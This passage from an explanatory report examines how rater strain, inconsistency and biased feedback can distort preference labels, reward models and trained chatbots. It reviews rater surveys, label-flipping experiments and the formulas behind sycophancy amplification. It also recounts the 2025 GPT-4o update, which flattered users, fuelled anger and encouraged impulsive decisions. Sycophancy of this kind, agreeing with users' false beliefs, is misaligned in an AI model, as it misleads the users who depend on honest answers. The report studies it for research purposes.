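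Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also argue that raters' judgments could shift together, because a few vendors employ many of them, often in the same region, with the same schedules, rules and material. Averaging their labels would then not remove the shift, and training could amplify it.

They have no direct evidence of such a shift in people who compare AI outputs. They support the idea partly with feelings as information and partly with attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. Feelings as information offers little support, because it predicts that a low mood makes both replies seem worse, which cancels out in a comparison. It also predicts that people discount a mood when they know its cause, and a rater who has spent the morning reading descriptions of abuse probably does.

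The argument therefore rests mostly on attachment theory, which concerns what distressed people seek for themselves, whereas a rater chooses comfort for a stranger. Months of exposure might make raters more sympathetic to users in trouble, but might equally make them numb, and a numb rater could find long validation tiresome and prefer the practical reply. In that case, the hypothesis would be wrong about the direction of the effect, though the labels would still depend on the rater's state.

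### Evidence of strain

The evidence that many data workers are under strain is much stronger than the evidence for the second half of the hypothesis. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. (AWU-CWA is a union that organises workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity is an advocacy group.) The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Fewer than a quarter had health insurance through their employer.

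In Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Ephantus Kanyugi, who helps lead a Kenyan association of 800 data labellers, describes zooming in on crime-scene photographs to outline dead people's wounds. He says labellers develop anxiety and depression and may work 20 hours a day.

The article also covers US lawsuits against Scale AI, one of the largest vendors. Workers say they had to chat with an AI about topics such as how to poison somebody or commit suicide. This is close to the direct route, since the distressing material was part of training a chatbot. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time, and offers mental-health resources and an anonymous hotline.

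These accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome, and 160 survey answers can't describe a global workforce. They are still decent evidence that many workers are poorly paid and that some are distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from preference ranking. The carry-over route depends on people doing both kinds of work, and public sources don't report how many do.

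None of this shows that strain changed any labels. The union survey's closest evidence about judgment concerns time and training. More than half of the workers given an expected time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks they weren't properly trained for. Both problems could make labels worse without any change in mood, so a developer worried about working conditions has more reason to start with them than with emotional contagion from upsetting prompts.

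### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. They compare each with what would happen if developers had simply made an AI warmer in general, which they assume would raise warmth about equally on every topic.

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The longer raters have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Companies' private records of individual raters |
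| 2. An affected AI's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions | Replies from public models |
| 3. Models trained by different groups of raters, under different conditions, differ most on emotional prompts | Replies from models known to differ in this way |
| 4. On distress prompts, affected models offer much more validation relative to practical suggestions | The same |
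| 5. On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often than a standard refusal | The same |

The first prediction is about raters, but the others are about the finished AI, whose replies outsiders can at least measure. For the fourth prediction, they would count the sentences that validate the user (V) and those that redirect them towards help or a solution (R), then calculate (V + 1)/(R + 1). A reply with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 6/2, or 3, while one with two of each scores 1.

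Testing the last three predictions requires knowing which models had raters under strain, as well as measuring the models' replies. Companies rarely publish that information. A proposed pilot study avoids this problem by comparing three versions of one open model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of training, using 200 prompts and five replies to each prompt from every version. The pilot is meant only to find out whether the measurements work. An AI, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, so a strong validating style in its replies wouldn't point to strained human raters.

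Even if the second prediction clearly succeeded, it would only weakly support the hypothesis, because developers can decide that a chatbot should be gentle with grieving people and brisk about tax forms, and well-rested raters may want the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design among their rival explanations. They also mention differences in architecture (such as a voice mode that makes an AI seem more emotional), users imagining warmth that isn't there, and system prompts (standing instructions from the developer) or later training that change the AI's manner. Several of these could operate at once, alongside an effect of rater state. They consider users' complaints that GPT-4o's successors felt colder to be consistent with the third prediction, but not confirmation of it.

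The first prediction is the one worth testing, but a simple trend wouldn't confirm it, because raters with long exposure may be getting different prompts by then, or the raters who disliked emotional replies may have quit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

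A vendor could learn something about the direct route without exposing raters to any extra distressing material. If it already shuffles its queue, some raters will by chance have read six distressing conversations in the past hour and others none. The vendor could compare how the two groups judge the same next pair, using only the labels, rater identities and timestamps in its records.

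## How stable are the preferences recorded in AI training data?

If a rater's state affects preference labels, the same person should sometimes judge the same outputs differently. Researchers have only recently started to measure how often this happens with AI outputs. Raters often contradict themselves, but some of the most striking figures also count judgments that aren't contradictions.

### Similar prompts, different scores

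Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had scored almost the same thing twice. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets use 100-point scales.

The researchers used a language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 for identical prompts. They kept pairs rated by the same person with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

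Some raters gave very different scores to the same or reworded material. One PRISM participant typed "Hello", got a standard greeting and an offer of help, and scored that exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, according to the researchers. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

But most of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM weren't exact repeats. Nearly all 136 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical replies, and only 44 of those 65 had replies from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the person gave different scores to different replies, as a rater should. The researchers don't report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so it's impossible to calculate how often an exact repeat got a different score.

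They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The 56.4% figure probably comes from a wider pool described in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent. In each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered the opening prompt, which gives up to six pairs of answers per conversation and 48,066 in total. Most of the wider pool may therefore be pairs of different models' answers to the same prompt.

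Even some of the 44 exact repeats may not be second judgments. After the opening turn, PRISM showed participants two replies from one model side by side, and a model sometimes produces the same reply twice. In one published example, a participant thanked the chatbot for its advice, received a reply that mentions investing money, and scored the exchange both 100 and 50. The participant seems more likely to have seen two copies of the reply on one screen than to have had the same exchange twice, word for word.

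Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. These scores could reflect lapses rather than changes of mind if the slider started in the middle and the rater left it there. In response to the general worry about inattention, Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But someone can pass those checks and still skip an occasional slider.

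### Seven pairs of prompts

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. The 673 pairs of scores come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the higher harm score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

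The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts made the same request in different words.

| Request | Scores within 15 points | 16 to 30 apart | More than 30 apart | Average score for each wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 89.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 63.3% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
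| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 17.6% | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

More than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points on the app and reactor requests, which is evidence of instability. About 113 of the 673 cases (17%) were changes of more than 15 points that the researchers wouldn't have predicted from their own reading of the prompts.

The ratings were unstable in two ways. On the app request, some raters' scores rose and others' fell, so the average hardly moved, as with random error. On the reactor request, the average fell by 15 points, which looks more like a shared shift. The wording may have caused the fall, or raters may have seen a real difference, since one version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

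### No opinion, or one formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues explain such changes with two ideas from research on surveys and decisions.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The changeable survey answers that the political scientist Philip Converse documented in 1964 are an example. People may give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers don't predict what people do, and offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically. A rater who has to score a greeting out of 100 may also have no opinion about it.

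When people construct a preference, as Slovic described, they rely on whichever considerations come to mind. One PRISM participant gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced to someone thinking about fairness and evasive to someone who wanted an answer.

Non-attitudes should mostly add random error, but constructed preferences can all shift in the same direction if the task brings the same consideration to everyone's mind. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Annotation Sensitivity*, using the tweets that Beck and colleagues later used to study order effects. They randomly assigned people to one of five screen layouts, all covering the same tweets. People labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when they ticked all the labels that applied on a single screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their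 tweets for hate speech before going back to judge them for offensive language.

Stable answers can also mislead. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would answer consistently on hidden repeats, even though they are measuring different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 exact repeats as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. The remaining four were measurement errors, such as a high score for a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

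The 57% rate of non-attitudes can't be generalized to all preference labels, because all 44 cases were selected for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. The researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. Their classification also depended partly on whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. That criterion made it almost certain that the 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be classified as non-attitudes, and all of them were.

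### Steadier or just stricter?

The paper's most worrying claim for developers is that dropping the most inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, between harmful and harmless. Inconsistency here doesn't mean giving two scores to the same item. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of that rater's scores

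A theme can include both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who tells them apart well should give a range of scores within it. Most raters had a ratio below 1, meaning their scores followed the themes more closely than chance would predict.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient. But strict raters may look consistent because the scale ends at 100. If a lenient rater gives three violent prompts scores of 60, 80 and 100, someone 30 points stricter would want to give 90, 110 and 130 but can only give 90, 100 and 100. The strict rater's scores vary less, even though both raters see the same differences between the prompts. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for this only if the ceiling compresses scores equally in every theme, but it compresses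 them most in the most harmful themes.

This matters for the flipped verdicts too. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with using everyone, verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. (If the 18.6% refers to the 17 prompts alone, there were about 91 prompts in total. If it combines both counts, there were about 150, and dropping the less consistent half changed only 11% of verdicts.)

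Any change that makes the group of raters stricter on average will flip some borderline prompts to "harmful". To show that inconsistency was responsible, the researchers would need to compare groups that were equally strict on average. They also do not establish whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Secretly swapped choices

Another way to test a preference is to swap what a person chose and see whether they notice. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. The rest of the time, many confidently explained a choice they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

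*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same trick on 50 online workers. Each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference labels. After some of the choices, a new page showed one reply, described it as the one the participant had selected, and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 trials, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant chose a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

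| What the justification described | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The reply the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The reply the participant had rejected | 42 | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

(AI models sorted the justifications, and Wu reports checking the classifications manually.)

Wu's experiment tests whether people remember and keep track of a choice, and gives little evidence about whether they would make the same choice again. Participants made each choice with both replies in front of them, and the software recorded it before the swap. A participant could choose the better reply and still miss the swap, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of the original choices were wrong, or even unstable.

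The justifications suggest that many choices had reasons behind them. When a swap went undetected and the justification matched one of the replies, 62% of the justifications described the reply the participant had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. Nine other participants never reported a swap during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

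The format probably made swaps easier to miss than they would be in ordinary rating work. Wu notes that professional tools often keep both replies visible, and that raters usually don't have to write a justification. Writing one could make people either more or less likely to notice a swap. (Wu also tested AI judges and trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels.)

In more than a fifth of the experiment's swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the reply they had turned down. A developer who asks raters to explain their choices therefore can't assume that they give the real reasons. Asking raters to confirm their recorded choices would also be a poor way to catch errors.

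### Agreement with others and with oneself

The direct test of stability is to show people the same pair of replies again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day retest in which people repeated 68% of their choices. They repeated 73.9% of the choices where they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is consistent with close calls being less stable, but with only 75 comparisons it could be chance. The overall rate is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 77%.

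A person who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat a choice 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (This ignores ties. The study counted a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement, so people reversed themselves less often than the remaining 32% suggests.)

If raters' errors are independent, they can't on average agree with each other more than they would agree with themselves when judging the same items twice. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters might therefore be close to the highest they could have reached, but nobody can tell without knowing how often they would have repeated their own choices.

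Agreement rates vary widely across other studies. In *TaP* (2025), people who could choose either reply or a tie agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time across 300 prompts. Wu reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's raters about 63% of the time, and that participants in the swap experiment agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, not much better than chance.

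*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of how consistent people are with their own earlier views, brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. In 2023 they had described in their own words how an AI should behave. Shown that description again, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is a generous test, because agreeing with a statement is easier than writing the same one again. Although 46.8% chose to edit their descriptions, most edits were small, so people's general wishes seem fairly stable.

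Participants' judgments of particular conversations were less stable. Each participant talked to four models side by side, then ranked them and scored them out of 100. The top-ranked model also got the highest score 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Roughly four in five pairs of models were in the same order under both methods. The same people judged the same conversations in one sitting, and only the form of the question changed.

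| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people choosing between two replies (InstructGPT) | 72.6% |
| Two people choosing between two replies or a tie (*TaP*) | Nearly 80% |
| Researchers and raters (HH-RLHF, reported by Wu) | About 63% |
| New participants and existing labels (Wu) | 56.1% |
| One person choosing again after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% |
| One person's favourite of four models, by ranking and by score (Kirk and colleagues) | 68.8% |

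The rows aren't directly comparable, because agreement depends on how different the replies are as well as on the raters. Scores can show much higher agreement: in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI replies, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. But if some replies are excellent and others useless, people's scores will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which of two good replies is better. Raters often have to make that kind of close choice when they give preference labels.

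*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how closely people agreed with each other, and with their own earlier ratings, when rating the similarity of two AI replies on a five-point scale. Agreement between people was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But when people saw a pair again much later, with the replies in reverse order, their second rating was always within one point of their first.

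That is a loose standard, since two random ratings on a five-point scale would meet it about half the time. Still, the result fits the claim in *Noise* that lasting differences between people matter more than changes within one person. However, the task was judging similarity, and people may be more consistent about that than about which reply they prefer.

### What could have changed the answer?

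People don't always repeat their judgments of AI outputs, but it is much less clear that tiredness, mood or earlier items are the reason. Participants in *PRISM-X* changed favourites between two questions in the same sitting, when their state had little time to change. The PluriHarms raters responded to different words. In the retest, the three days between sessions left time for moods to change, but also for people to forget why they had chosen a reply or to reconsider a close call.

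A researcher would need a baseline to separate these causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters who judge the same comparison twice repeat their choice 80% of the time when both judgments come early in a shift, but 70% when one comes early and the other late. Most of the changed answers would then be unrelated to working time, because a fifth of choices change even when both are made early. The extra ten percentage points would be evidence that working time affects choices. If changed answers went in both directions equally often, the effect would be added noise, whereas a consistent shift towards warmer replies would suggest attribute reweighting.

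Existing datasets rarely allow this comparison, because the more widely used ones lack repeated items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that timestamps are often available, but rater identities are less reliable, and records of breaks, workload and earlier items are usually missing. A 5pm timestamp is of little use unless we know whether the rater started at 9am or 4.30pm.

PRISM identifies its raters, who typically had six conversations in a task that took 70 minutes on average. But they wrote their own prompts, so each conversation was about something new. If a rater's scores fell by the sixth conversation, the rater might have been getting tired, or the chatbots might have been giving worse answers to harder questions.

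## How does a distorted label become a distorted model?

A small shift in raters' choices could shrink or grow when developers fit the reward model, and again when they use it to train the AI. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how one shift would carry through both steps, starting from their hypothesis that strained raters favour comforting replies. The same arithmetic would apply to tiredness or any other state that pushes choices in one direction. Their inputs are illustrative, so the example explains the mechanism but does not estimate the size of the effect in a real system.

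### A shift of three points

Suppose raters in their usual state are evenly split between a warm reply and a matter-of-fact one. A fifth of the labels come from raters in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the warm reply. Its share of all the labels is then

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53

The Bradley-Terry formula converts an even split into a score gap of zero and a 53% share into a gap of log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. A reward model that fits this pair exactly will score the warm reply 0.12 points higher.

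A bias in the label for a single pair hardly matters. But if the same bias recurs across thousands of conversations with upset users, the reward model can learn to give slightly higher scores for whatever the favoured replies have in common, such as opening with sympathy. It will then do the same for replies no rater has seen.

Fifteen points is a generous assumption. The results of the Swedish nurse study made it unlikely that tiredness raised the use of default ratings by more than about five points. With five points, the warm reply gets 51% of the labels and the gap is 0.04.

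### The penalty sets the multiplier

The next step depends on the penalty for moving away from the AI's starting point. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the strength of this penalty as λ (it is the β in the formula for the training score given earlier). If training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the AI would produce each reply with a probability proportional to

probability at the start × exp(reward / λ)

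An extra 0.12 points of reward therefore multiplies the odds of the warm reply over the other by exp(0.12/λ). The table shows the effect on an AI that would otherwise give the two replies equally often.

| λ | Odds of the warm reply multiplied by | Share of warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

When λ is 1, the AI reproduces the raters' split. When λ is less than 1, it exaggerates the majority's preference. Developers usually want this, because if 73% of raters prefer the clearer of two explanations, the AI should give the clearer one nearly every time. But the formula exaggerates a preference caused by distress just as much as one based on careful reading.

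Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Two projects with the same λ can put very different amounts of pressure on their AIs.

The formula also describes an endpoint that real training may never reach, so its results should not be read as forecasts. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started one training run with λ at 0.01. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds by more than 160,000 for a gap of 0.12.

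The shift matters most when the replies are otherwise nearly tied. If raters in their usual state prefer the matter-of-fact reply by 60% to 40%, the same three-point shift makes it 57% to 43%. At λ = 0.1, the AI would give the warm reply 5.6% of the time instead of 1.7%. The odds of a warm reply have again more than tripled, but few users would notice.

### Raters who shift together

Raters who work in the same team may give correlated labels. Survey statisticians measure the cost of this with the design effect:

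design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 20.9. A thousand raters who each supply one label then provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The average shift is still three points, because it depends only on how many labels come from the altered state and how much that state changes them. Correlation makes the shift harder to detect. The standard error of the warm reply's share is about 1.6 points with a thousand independent labels, but about 7 points with an effective sample of 48, where a three-point shift would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

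Nobody has measured ρ among people who compare AI outputs, and 0.1 is higher than the example would produce. If the altered state affected a random fifth of the teams and made their members 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warm reply, ρ would be only about 0.014, leaving roughly 260 effective labels. A correlation of 0.1 would require other shared influences, such as a team leader's reading of the instructions.

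Correlation also makes any one dataset less predictable. Suppose five teams each have a 20% chance of being in the altered state. There is a 33% chance that no team is affected and a 26% chance that two or more are, which would mean a shift of at least six points. The shift averages three points over many datasets, but a developer may train on only one.

### Labels flipped at random

Researchers can test the first step by damaging labels on purpose. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two types of reward model on the damaged labels, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs that kept their original labels.

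Wu measured the reward margin, which is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen reply than the rejected one on average. It fell to half its original size when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen reply scores higher, fell much more slowly. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the undamaged model |
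|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

At 10%, the damaged model reversed about one in nine of the undamaged model's rankings, yet accuracy fell by less than a point. The undamaged model was often wrong too, so many of the reversals corrected its errors. About 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong, and about 5% went from wrong to right. A developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the change.

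Random flips reduce the margin between two replies before they reduce accuracy. If raters are almost evenly split on a pair, flipping a quarter of the labels halves the fitted gap. If they favour one reply by 95% to 5%, flipping 16% is enough to halve it. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, and the better reply stays ahead until more than half of the labels are flipped.

Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the closest pairs or the clearest ones. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal and changed the smaller model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, while flipping the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact and changed 23%. Rater state could therefore be more damaging if it mainly affects close calls, but the reason for the difference is unclear. In the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing a label changes its effect on the fitted gap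 by the same amount whether the pair is close or clear. Some other difference between the two sets of pairs must be responsible, and it might not exist in another dataset.

To test whether the damage affected an AI's output, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best one for each prompt. An undamaged reward model then scored the picks. Choosing from all 64 replies with the undamaged model raised the average score by 0.335 points over a random reply. Choosing with a model trained on 50% flipped labels gave no improvement, as expected, since such labels contain no information about which reply is better.

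The scores that the damaged models gave their chosen replies still rose as they had more replies to choose from. Wu describes this as an illusion of progress, though it would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight. A rising reward score is therefore no evidence that the labels were sound.

Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to simulate the effects of rater state. Suppose raters prefer an accurate reply to a warm one by 52% to 48%. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers the accurate reply's share to 51.2%, which is still a majority. A three-point shift towards warmth lowers it to 49%, and the reward model learns the opposite preference. Real errors are also spread unevenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically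 produce more disagreement. Wu's experiments show how much random error a reward model can tolerate, but not how much bias.

### Labels tilted in one direction

Zhang and colleagues provide a closer comparison because their added labels all favoured the same feature. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every reply containing a bulleted list or bold text. They then added a few pairs in which the two replies differed only in formatting, and always labelled the formatted one as better.

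| Biased pairs added, as a share of the original data | Reward model prefers the version with a list | Reward model prefers the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

About 100 biased pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists by 20 percentage points, and about 500 raised it by 26.

These figures look far more alarming than Wu's, but the test pairs differed only in formatting, so even a tiny bonus for lists could decide the winner. The results don't show that the reward model would prefer a bad answer with a list to a good one without. The researchers had also removed all other lists from the training data, so nothing in it contradicted the biased pairs. Real data would include counterexamples, such as warm replies that raters rejected because the advice was poor. A change in rater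 state would also shift many labels slightly, whereas these biased pairs all favored lists.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the bias carried over to the finished AI. They used two main training methods, both with their reward models scoring the replies. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm of the kind used for InstructGPT, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the AI to favour the better reply in each pair. Ordinary DPO, which used a fixed set of the AI's replies, made the AI use more lists and bold text. PPO and a version of DPO that collected new replies after each round increased the formatting further.

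Training on fresh replies probably gives a bias more chances to grow. Once an AI starts using more lists, the reward model scores more replies with lists, and the next round reinforces them. The researchers suggest that formatting is also easier to change than quality. Sympathy may be similar, since an AI can more easily add a kind opening sentence than improve its medical advice.

The type of reward model affects how much of the labels' bias it learns. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, trained reward models on labels with a deliberate gender bias. Standard reward models largely reproduced the bias. Models that had to compute their score from a list of named qualities reproduced much less of it, because they had fewer ways to represent it. Reward models can also rely on superficial features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found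 that this happens often and that imbalances in the training data may contribute to it.

### When training amplifies a bias

A reward model that slightly favours warmth doesn't always produce a warmer AI. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for when a bias in the reward will grow. The paper is about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it, but the formula applies to any trait that a reply either has or lacks.

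Let p be the share of the AI's replies that agree with the user before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/λ) among those agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average among replies that correct the user. Then

change in the share that agree = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Sycophancy increases if m₁ is greater than m₀ and decreases if m₁ is smaller. When optimisation is light (large λ), the condition for an increase simplifies to agreeing replies having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

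Because of the p(1 − p) term, training increases agreement only slightly if the AI almost never agreed beforehand. If m₁ is 3.3 times m₀, an AI that agreed 30% of the time will agree 59% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only about 3%. Similarly, a reward for comfort would have little effect where the AI almost never gives a comforting reply, such as when it is asked to convert miles to kilometres.

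The effect of heavy optimisation is harder to predict, because a few very high scores can dominate the average of exp(reward/λ). In an invented example, every correcting reply scores 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0.5 and the other 10% score 2, for an average of 0.65. If the AI agreed 30% of the time before training, that rate falls to 26% at λ = 1, but under heavier optimisation it rises to 31% at λ = 0.5 and 71% at λ = 0.25. A developer who compared only the average scores, or tested only a lightly trained version, would expect sycophancy to fall.

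Shapira and colleagues also connect the reward gap to raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds of a rater picking an agreeing reply over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters pick agreeing replies more often. For example, if raters picked the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they would pick it 54% of the time overall. The average log-odds would still be slightly negative, so light training would make the AI less sycophantic.

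The researchers collected 128 replies to each of many prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. They had instructed the AI to agree with the user in half of the replies and to correct the user in the other half. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the result more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

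This is good evidence that a reward gap predicts which way the AI's behaviour will shift, but weaker evidence that raters created the gap. The experiment started with finished reward models and didn't study the raters. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Preference labels aren't the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from before, during and after the later stages of training. All the models that had received only the initial training on text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer when a user merely objected was largely absent in these models, but every model with further training did it. That training included imitation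 of good answers as well as preference training, so labels may be responsible for only part of the change. The same caution applies to blaming raters for an overly comforting chatbot.

### The 2025 GPT-4o update

Feedback helped distort a released model, according to OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a version that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

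OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the problem. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

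Adding a signal such as users' ratings to an AI's training reward can reverse its incentives, even if users don't become any fonder of flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward subtracts one point for flattery and users' ratings add two. If the main reward gets 90% of the weight and the ratings get 10%, flattery lowers the AI's total reward by 0.7 points. With a 60–40 split, flattery raises it by 0.2.

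The company's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Nothing in the account suggests that tired or distressed raters caused the update's behaviour. The ratings came from ordinary users judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes sycophancy worse, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it. Their explanation involves lasting beliefs rather than passing moods. The case shows that biased feedback can contribute to a visible change in a widely used AI, even when other signals work against that change.

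### Too much optimisation

Even if every label were right, an AI could learn the wrong thing by training too hard against an imperfect reward model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic experiments on this in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised against those. They could then use the gold model's scores to check when the AI was really improving.

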